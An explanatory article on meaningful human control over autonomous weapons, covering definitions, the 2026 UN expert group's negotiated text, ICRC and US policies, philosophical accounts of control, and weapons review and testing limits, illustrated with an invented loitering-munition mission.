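# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: what a command centre must monitor, justify and be able to stop

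## Autonomous weapons, command centres and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. People build it, switch it on and decide where and for how long it works, but nobody chooses the particular missile or vehicle it hits. Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, limit and be able to affect a weapon's use of force well enough to be accountable for it. States, lawyers and campaigners have disagreed about exactly what it requires since a British organisation introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. Much of the control has to come from a command centre, where a commander and staff receive reports from weapons and units and send them orders.

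### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, however simple its machinery. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a person activates the system, which then strikes when the heat, shape, speed or radar signal its sensors detect fits a target profile. A target profile describes what the system may attack in terms a sensor can measure. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The international lawyer Aurel Sari would exclude most mines, arguing in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a mine merely reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets.

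Weapons already in service differ a good deal in how much they do without an operator. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range against missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. In automatic operation, according to Sari, the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, fires and checks the result without operator input. The crew can watch the attack and stop it. The gun's targets are military by nature, and few civilians are present where it fires.

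The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The people who launch it choose the area. The munition then searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation, so the people who launched it do not know which radar it will hit or when.

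A drone with terminal guidance does much less by itself. The operator flies it by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the ICRC's definition this drone is not an autonomous weapon, because "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen does not amount to selecting one. Sari reaches the same conclusion by arguing that to select ordinarily means to choose among alternatives, and that none remain once the operator has marked the vehicle.

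The same hardware can fall on either side of this line. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank. The same distinction applies to radar-hunting weapons. When a crew fires an American HARM missile at one known radar, the missile homes on that radar's emissions without selecting a target. The Harpy also homes on emissions, but it selects the target itself. A commander therefore needs to know who or what selected the target, and cannot tell this from the weapon's name alone.

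States have not fully agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, found no universally accepted definition. In September 2026, the Chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons explained that the group's working definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

### The steps of an attack

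An attack has five steps: find an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, strike, and assess the result. Military doctrine divides these steps further. Sari describes how NATO screens possible targets for planned attacks in several stages. Political authorities specify which kinds of target may be considered. Staff then gather intelligence on each candidate, check whether it is a lawful target and rank it against the others. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object is the one their superiors approved. NATO uses a shorter procedure for targets that turn up during an operation.

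A machine could in principle take over any of these tasks, and software already does parts of many of them, but no existing system does them all. Sari considers it unrealistic for a weapon in the field to do so, because it would need computing power close to that of an intelligence headquarters and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. As the three examples show, autonomous weapons take over the last steps of the process.

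| Step | Ship's close-in gun | Radar-seeking loitering munition | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine | Machine, inside an area that people chose | Operator, by video |
| Identify | Machine | Machine, against a signature library | Operator |
| Decide | People set the criteria; machine applies them | People set the criteria; machine applies them | Operator, for this one target |
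| Strike | Machine | Machine | Operator orders it; software steers the last stretch |
| Assess | Machine, with the crew watching | People, with other sensors | People, with other sensors |

Ordinary language is most misleading in the third row. The Harpy makes no judgment about its target. People decided beforehand that a certain kind of emission means a hostile radar, and that a hostile radar in this area may be attacked. The munition attacks when it detects a match, without further approval. For this reason, the ICRC maintains that the decision to attack always belongs to the person who launches the weapon. But that person decides before anyone has seen the target. If the radar has since parked beside a clinic, the clinic is not taken into account unless someone foresaw that possibility or is still watching.

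### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often describe a person's role in an attack by their position relative to a loop. A person is in the loop when the system cannot strike until that person approves. A person is on the loop when they supervise a system that acts by itself and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene between activation and strike, although they still chose the area, the target profile and the moment of launch.

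The first two positions correspond to consent mode, in which the system fires only if a person approves, and veto mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. With one target and an attentive operator, the two may give identical results, but they differ when the operator does not respond. If another alarm distracts the operator for twenty seconds, or the radio link drops, the target escapes in consent mode, whereas in veto mode the weapon strikes and the person who was on the loop is in effect out of it.

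Veto mode exists because some threats leave no time for consent mode. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds, and a crew that had to approve each burst of fire might well lose the ship. A radar on a truck is seldom such an urgent target, though its crew may switch it off or drive away. Strictly speaking, a weapon in consent mode is not operating as an autonomous weapon system, since a person intervenes in the decision, but a single switch can turn it into one.

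According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, and most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. It also sees militaries relaxing these practices, with more mobile weapons, a wider range of targets and swarms.

### Who does what, and under which rules

The commander orders the mission, sets its limits and is responsible for it. The operator watches and directs the system during the mission on the commander's behalf, and in consent or veto mode is usually the person who approves or stops a strike. A legal adviser tells the commander whether the plan, the target profile and the expected harm comply with the law. The adviser does not command, and the commander remains responsible even when the advice is favourable. Higher headquarters makes the decisions that the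 commander may not make alone. In NATO practice, the alliance's political council defines the permitted sets of targets, sensitive targets are sent for strategic or national review, and approved lists go to the units that carry out the attacks.

All of them work under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its principles matter most here:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
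- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage you expect.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

Assessing proportionality, in particular, takes more than calculation. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that launched the phrase "meaningful human control", observed that nobody can explain where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, and that finding it takes moral judgement.

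Lawyers also disagree about when a person must make these judgements. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might carry out anywhere in its area and at any time in its mission. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object. If the ICRC is right, lawful use depends almost entirely on strict limits set before launch, whereas on Sari's account some of the checking must still be done while the weapon is in the air.

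### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Article 36 compared that promise with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could be entirely legal. If both statements were true, "human control" committed the government to very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

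Article 36's paper asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target area, why each object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. An operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. The paper came out on 23 April 2013, with the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

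UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that others adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the policy world still had to define the term. Sceptics doubt that it has. In *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Masoud Zamani finds no clear and enforceable standard in the phrase and thinks it more useful for designing and reviewing weapons than for directing them in battle.

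Roff and Moyes start from the premise that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. An operator might see a red box, the word "radar" and a countdown from five, with no picture of the surroundings and no reason for the match. The operator presses the button, as on the previous thirty occasions, and would have done so even if the box had marked a bus with a faulty transmitter. The press then has no effect on who lives or dies and only puts a person's name in the log. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such automatic approval more likely.

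A person can also control a weapon without approving each shot. A warship captain who switches on a close-in gun for ten minutes on an empty stretch of sea does not approve individual shots, but knows what the sensor responds to, what is nearby and when the gun will stop. Article 36 noted that people who defend the use of such guns rely on this combination of understanding and limits, and criticised British doctrine for giving no guidance on how tight the limits must be.

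### An invented mission

Researchers often use scenarios to work through legal and technical questions. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) does this for autonomous weapons. The mission below is also invented, including all its figures.

Twelve loitering munitions spend 90 minutes searching an area of 20 by 15 kilometres for mobile air-defence radars. They cruise at 40 metres per second and dive at 60. One operator and one commander run the mission from a command centre. The commander allows at most four engagements, each being one attack on one target.

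The area is 300 square kilometres, or 25 for each munition. In a dive, a munition covers 600 metres in ten seconds. At cruising speed, it crosses the long side of the area in a little over eight minutes and can fly 216 kilometres in the hour and a half available. One operator has to follow up to 18 hours of combined flight by the twelve munitions in that time, which leaves seven and a half minutes of undivided attention for each. Since only four may attack, someone or something has to count the attacks across all twelve and hold back the rest.

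The mission is easier to justify than most because of its target. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so its legal status will probably not change in 90 minutes, but its surroundings can. A truck-mounted radar may leave an open field and stop between houses. It would still be a lawful kind of target, but an attack on it may cause excessive civilian harm.

The people in the command centre have these tasks, in order of time:

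- Before launch, the commander fixes the mission limits, meaning the bounds on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. With the legal adviser, the commander checks the target profile against what else in the area might resemble it. The commander also chooses consent or veto mode and settles the lost-link behaviour, which is what a munition does when it can no longer communicate with the command centre.
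- During the 90 minutes, the operator receives reports on where the munitions are, what they have detected and what has gone wrong with them, and follows all twelve at once. The operator and commander judge whether each proposed engagement is justified. If it is not, they must order an abort, a halt to an engagement or a whole mission already under way, early enough for the munition to obey.
- After the last munition has struck, landed or gone down, the staff assess the results and secure the records. They investigate anything that went wrong, and the commander answers for the mission to superiors, to courts if need be, and to the public.

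## The standards a commander has to meet

International humanitarian law binds every commander in war, but none of its treaties deals with autonomous weapons as a class. An expert group of states, the ICRC, the US Department of Defense and two philosophers at Delft have tried to define what commanders must do when they use such weapons. They all want people to remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about whether a decision made before launch is enough or somebody must still be able to change it while the weapon is in the air.

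### What states agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980. Its five protocols each set rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). In 2023 its member states told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons by consensus. The mandate left open what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met for thirty days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states were part of the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Under the consensus rule,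 any of them could block a sentence, and several did in the last week.

The adopted definition covers any combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari, who quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), sees a problem for command centres. The components only have to operate together, so a distant sensor or analysis software might count as part of the weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack. A state might then have to give that software the same legal review as a new weapon.

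The United Nations transcript shows that before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch also put on record how to read a disputed phrase about groups of targets. Under this reading, people have chosen the group if they picked out a particular formation when planning the attack, but the system counts as autonomous if they named only a category and it chooses among the objects in that category. The twelve munitions in the invented mission count as autonomous because "any mobile air-defence radar in these 300 square kilometres" is a category. If the staff had located three radars of one battery and sent the munitions against those three, the commander could argue that people had selected the targets.

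The adopted text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. In den Bosch described the requirement in these terms a week later, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The order of the words took months of argument. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and other provisions had also changed by September.

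| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Draft of 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States must refrain | Kept | Deleted |
| Technical qualities | None named | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Explainability deleted |

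The December draft was also the most concrete about what commanders should be able to do. It called for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and for a way to switch the weapon off in time or have it disable itself. The system was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The draft would also have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By July the restriction to targets that are military by nature had gone, as the ICRC complained in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In the final week the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were also asking the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements. The commander of the invented mission, who allows four engagements, would have been following the December draft exactly.

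### Why the order of two words mattered

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" means that "human" no longer describes the control, which could then come from software, procedures or the design of the weapon. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase was easily read as requiring continuous human control over the system while it operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs, and that the judgement that applies the law must stay human. Portugal maintained that control must be inherently human. The chair's proposed text still specified that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly, which was enough for Greece to accept the new wording, although it preferred the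 old one.

"Indirectly" can be interpreted broadly. Bangladesh feared that it would allow human involvement to become remote or procedural. Suppose a commander approves the target profile on Monday, another officer launches the weapon on Thursday, and nobody watches the flight. Both have exercised some indirect control, but neither has looked at where a munition will strike.

Delegations also disagreed over whether the practical measures were binding. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to choose among them according to circumstances. The ICRC held that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary. It argued that commanders already had flexibility because the measures set no maximum area or flight time. On 3 September the chair's new draft added "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors that people should weigh.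 Sri Lanka warned that the phrase could turn a legal duty into a preference, since almost any check can look infeasible in intense fighting. The transcript of that day's sitting, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also records the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' concern that states would treat the measures as a list of options.

Türkiye joined the consensus with a reservation, declaring that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

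### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

A representative of Nottingham University defined the four technical qualities for the group. Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability means people can anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Traceability means recording and keeping enough data to reconstruct what the weapon did, and explainability means people can understand why it behaved as it did.

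A single munition could have some of these qualities and lack others. If it matched the right kind of radar in 97 out of 100 trials (an invented figure), it would be fairly reliable, but the commander would learn little from that result about its predictability, such as how it would treat a civilian weather radar of an untested make. If the munition dives at the weather radar, investigators can use a complete log to trace the signal that set it off, but they may still be unable to explain why the software scored that signal as hostile, particularly if a neural network did the scoring.

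The United States wanted to delete the paragraph that contained these terms. Israel supported the deletion, saying that nobody had explained what standard "traceable" set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye could accept predictability with a qualifier such as "adequately", because nobody can guarantee absolutely how a learning system or a human operator will behave. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability and could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability. Austria, Chile, Pakistan and Peru regretted the loss of "explainable".

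Switzerland asked how a commander could comply with international humanitarian law, and in particular estimate collateral damage, when using a weapon whose effects nobody can predict. The question is hard to answer because a commander who cannot anticipate the harm cannot judge proportionality. The case for requiring explainability before launch is weaker than the case for predictability, since a commander may know from good tests how a munition behaves without knowing why. An explanation becomes urgent after a wrong strike, because someone has to decide whether the other munitions may keep flying.

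The paragraph was still in dispute a day before the group adopted its report. In den Bosch later summarised the adopted measures as resting on a requirement that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, without listing the four qualities. During the talks, according to the United Nations transcript, one delegation had asked for a system predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement. This way of applying the qualities would suit a command centre. For each unexplained feature, the commander could ask whether knowing more would change the decision to launch.

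### Two more years of drafting

The elements are not binding by themselves. The expert group recommended that the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse them and decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee concerned, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

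Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference, too, needed consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for a treaty, so it produced none, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 20 November it gave the expert group until 2028 to continue drafting and left the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

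Russia accepts that IHL applies in full and that human control is an important means of complying with it, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It sees no convincing argument for further prohibitions and thinks that autonomous weapons may reduce harm. During the drafting, it tried to replace "prohibited in all circumstances" with "must not be used", and "should" with "are encouraged to". The United States would accept "must" where the sentence restated an existing obligation, and it wanted the text to link the technical measures explicitly to compliance with IHL.

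Many of the states that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban the weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. Norway defended the word "prohibited" for this reason, though it conceded that Russia's wording meant more or less the same. Austria was openly disappointed with the September text, from which a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute, but argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report fails to reflect all the progress made but provides a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

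### The ICRC: control over effects

The ICRC's delegate told the expert group that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and that this follows from existing duties to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC does not hold that a person must steer the weapon or approve each strike. On its view, a commander can exercise control by choosing a small area, a short time and a narrow class of target, provided that these limits make the consequences foreseeable.

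Some weapons could not meet these standards however carefully the commander set their limits. The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians at serious risk, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ban would not cover a radar-seeking munition, even though its strike may kill the radar's crew, because it detects radar emissions and has no target profile of a person.

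For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would permit only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers at noon is a military objective by use, but it may be full of schoolchildren by two o'clock. A weapon that received its instructions at noon would have no way to detect the change. A decision to attack a military radar stays sound for longer after launch. Both restrictions would go beyond restating IHL, which is largely why Russia and the United States resist a treaty that might contain them.

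### The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American commanders have had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central provision requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a person in the loop.

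Much of the directive applies before a weapon reaches a command centre. Senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. Guns such as the Phalanx, which defend a crewed ship under an operator's supervision, are exempt. A munition that searches for radars on its own would normally need both approvals. Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Operators need an interface that is easy to understand, shows the system's status and gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

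The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended or, if it cannot, to stop or seek further input from the operator. It also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. American negotiators in Geneva thus opposed a paragraph whose concepts partly resemble their own department's policy. Their objection more likely reflects concern that the terms might become international law than indifference to the qualities themselves.

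The Congressional Research Service explains that the "appropriate" level of judgement can differ between weapons, and that it concerns how, when, where and why people employ a weapon more than whether they control it manually. A sailor under missile attack and a staff officer with a day to plan cannot give a decision equal thought. But the directive sets no minimum, so two commanders could run the same radar hunt, one in consent mode with a fresh picture of every target and the other with no radio link after launch, and both could call their level of judgement appropriate.

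In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States explained why it preferred judgement to control. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon might still approve its recommendations by reflex, exercising hardly any judgement. Automation can also carry out a person's judgement better than the person could manually. The paper's example is an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent, then returns control. The pilot has less control for those few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants.

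The first half of this argument is right, and Roff and Moyes made much the same point about operators who press a button without understanding. The aircraft example proves less, because a pilot almost always wants to avoid the ground, so the system can serve the pilot's purpose without a fresh judgement. Whether a commander wants to destroy a particular radar depends on what is next to it. A judgement made at launch can still govern a strike an hour later if little has changed, or if someone can act on the change, and either condition brings back a form of control.

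The table applies the standards to the invented mission. It also includes, for comparison, Article 36's original 2013 proposal, which is stricter than anything states are now discussing.

| Standard | Before launch | During the 90 minutes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, drafts of 2025–26 | Legal review, testing and training; limits on the operation | A responsible chain of command; no significant change of mission parameters without a person | People answer for their decisions; the state has a procedure for incidents |
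| ICRC | A profile that fits only military radars; limits tight enough to make every strike foreseeable | People can intervene and switch the munitions off | Records allow staff to trace each engagement |
| US directive | Senior approval, realistic tests, trained operators | Munitions keep to the intended time and area, or stop or ask | New tests after any change to the system |
| Article 36 (2013) | Adequate information about the area, the targets and the weapon's effects | A person starts each attack by a positive action | Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack answer for it |

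Only Article 36's version would require the commander to use consent mode. The others could allow veto mode. The American standard could also allow a flight without any radio link, if senior officials had approved the weapon for such use and the commander judged it appropriate.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven borrow an idea about free will from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child in the road controls the car in this sense even when the road is empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the idea into two conditions for machines.

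The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Tracking in this sense does not mean following a munition's position on a map. The *tracing condition* requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, and must appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

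One can test whether the invented mission satisfies the tracking condition by changing a relevant fact and checking whether the outcome would change too. The commander has a reason to attack hostile radars and a reason to spare civilians. If the radar switches off, a munition that homes on emissions loses its target, perhaps for a good reason or perhaps only because the crew are hiding. If an ambulance parks beside a radar that is still transmitting, the munition's behaviour stays the same, so on its own it responds to the reason to attack radars but not to the reason to spare civilians.

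But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people and procedures as parts of the system. An operator who sees the ambulance and vetoes the strike makes the system responsive, even though the munition has not changed. If the radio link fails, the operator can no longer veto the strike. A mission that meets the condition at minute 20 can therefore fail it at minute 50, unless the munition is set to hold fire when it loses the link or the commander has chosen an area where ambulances do not go.

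Tracing raises a different difficulty, because what it requires of one person may be split between two. An engineer knows how the signature library scores a doubtful signal, but has never heard of this valley and does not expect to be held responsible for a strike there. The commander knows the valley and expects to be held responsible, but may know only the library's name. Adding people to the chain does not help unless one of them meets the whole condition, so the usual remedy is to teach the commander enough about the library to foresee its likely mistakes. A commander who knows that certain weather radars resemble the target, and has looked up where they are, comes much closer to meeting the condition.

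The account explains well why pressing a button can be worthless as a form of control and why a person may control a weapon without touching it. It gives less guidance on whose reasons should count when they conflict. The operator may want to hit the radar before it moves, while the commander wants to save two munitions and the law requires another look at the houses. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), arrange reasons by their distance from the action, from an operator's immediate intention to a society's general norms. This ordering does not settle whose reasons should prevail. Neither paper states how reliably a system must respond to reasons to count as under human control.

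### Control or command

The military ethicist Kate Devitt prefers the word "command" to "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) starts from the problem that some operations run faster than people can think, while others run so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. A 90-minute search may include both, with an hour in which nothing happens and then two munitions reporting radars within the same five seconds. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients set down what treatment they want in case they later cannot speak for themselves. A commander would deliberate beforehand, without hurry, and set down what the weapon may do in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

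The word "command" also fits how armies work. A captain who sends a patrol beyond radio range does not control it in the engineer's sense, but nobody calls the patrol uncontrolled. The captain gives it a task, a boundary and a purpose, and remains responsible for the order. Speaking of command also emphasises planning, when there is time to consult a lawyer and discuss the map, and discourages the pretence that an operator with four seconds to press a button is making the decision.

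However, if the patrol finds a wedding party at the target, the sergeant can hold fire, because the sergeant understands what the captain wanted. In the medical comparison, a doctor at the bedside likewise interprets the patient's directive in light of the patient's condition that day. Nobody does this for the commander's directive once a munition is in flight. A headquarters that regards the decision as complete at launch also has less reason to pay for a jam-resistant radio link, a second operator or fresh pictures of the area, so the ability to intervene can lapse without anyone having decided to give it up.

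Delegates in Geneva had the same argument. One proposed phrase would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The objection is persuasive for a ship under missile attack, but less so for munitions that may circle for an hour before finding a target, because people then have time to notice that refugees have moved into the area.

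An advance directive could allow for this by stating, for example, that permission to attack ends when the latest picture of the area is more than ten minutes old or when a munition loses its link. The operator would then have to keep monitoring the area for the permission to remain valid, and there would be little difference between command and control. Without such a clause, a munition that finds its target radar at minute 70 attacks based on what the commander knew before launch.

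## Setting the limits before launch

The commander has the most control before launch, when there is still time to choose a smaller area, a shorter flight, another weapon or no attack at all. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the legal scholar Tim McFarland distinguishes the direct control of someone who aims and pulls a trigger from the wider measures that keep force within the law, such as weapons reviews, training and rules of engagement. People who use an autonomous weapon give up much of the direct control. McFarland describes their remaining role as managing risk by watching for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely and responding to them. Before launch, this means finding out how the weapon could go wrong where it will be used and limiting the harm if it does.

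### What the weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The commander has to know what the weapons reviewers assumed. According to the ICRC, they judge a weapon in its normal or expected circumstances of use. If they expected the munition to fly over empty desert with a working radio link, their approval gives little assurance about using it in a valley with villages and radio jamming.

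The ICRC also holds that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects. If engineers add six types of radar to a munition's signature library the night before launch, the airframe and warhead stay the same, but the munition will now attack objects it would have ignored before. By the ICRC's test, the old review no longer covers it. The commander should check that the munitions carry the software and library versions the reviewers approved.

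Devitt describes how Australia spreads these decisions over five stages: design, testing and review, strategic guidance, the decision to deploy, and the decision to employ the weapon. Targeting permissions and operating parameters belong to the last stage, where the commander of a single mission makes most of the decisions. Devitt wants commanders to be involved much earlier, while engineers can still build in the limits and safeguards that commanders will need.

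### What 300 clean trials prove

According to the test report in the invented mission, the testers showed the munition 300 vehicles that were not air-defence radars, and it wrongly identified none of them as a radar. This result does not firmly rule out a true error rate of 1%. A munition with that error rate has a 0.99 chance of getting each vehicle right, and so a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting all 300 right.

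The rule of three gives this limit quickly. If there are no errors in *n* trials, the highest error rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* ≈ 3. For 300 error-free trials, the limit is about 1%. A single error in those 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to lower the limit to 0.1%.

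Only trials with the wrong kind of vehicle count towards this figure. If half of the 300 trials had used real radars, those would have measured how often the munition misses its target, and the other 150 would have left an error rate of 2% possible. Devitt recommends presenting uncertain estimates to commanders as a range, because the width of the range shows how much is known. A test report is more useful if it gives the error rate as "between zero and 1%" instead of recording "no errors".

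Even this range holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the mission. If the testers had filmed ten vehicles thirty times each, they would have had little more than ten independent trials, and the true error rate could be as high as 26% even if they recorded no errors. If only 20 of the 300 vehicles had stood among buildings, the upper limit on the error rate in built-up areas would be about 14%, however well the munition did elsewhere.

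Devitt gives the example of a ground robot whose software classifies an object as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model. It may be reliable in normal light, but the enemy may have set up cardboard wheels to deceive the sensor, or in fog the software may classify every vehicle as a truck. More trials in good weather would reveal neither problem. Decoys are particularly hard to test for because the enemy designs them after studying the weapon.

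A weapon can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier who correctly identifies someone as a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The soldier is right by luck, since the organisation also helps combatants. If every radar in the trials stood on grass and every other vehicle on a road, camera-based software could likewise score perfectly by recognising roads. The commander should therefore compare the test conditions with the mission's terrain, weather, radio traffic and vehicles, and not assume the weapon will work in conditions the testers left out.

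### Fixing the four limits

Each limit excludes some possible mistakes, at the price of letting some radars escape.

| Limit | Invented mission | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Listed types of mobile air-defence radar | Fewer objects can set off an attack | Munitions ignore new or altered radars |
| Area | 20 by 15 km | Staff can survey it for civilians and look-alikes | Radars just outside it survive |
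| Duration | 90 minutes | Less time for the surroundings to change | Radars that stay silent may escape |
| Number of engagements | Four | A ceiling on the harm if the profile is wrong | A fifth radar survives |

The choice of target profile matters most. Objects that are military by nature keep their legal status for longer and are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. In the ICRC's comparison, a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike the similar trucks of fleeing civilians. A commander who adds the radar's supply lorries to the profile would thus put every civilian lorry in the area at risk of being struck by mistake.

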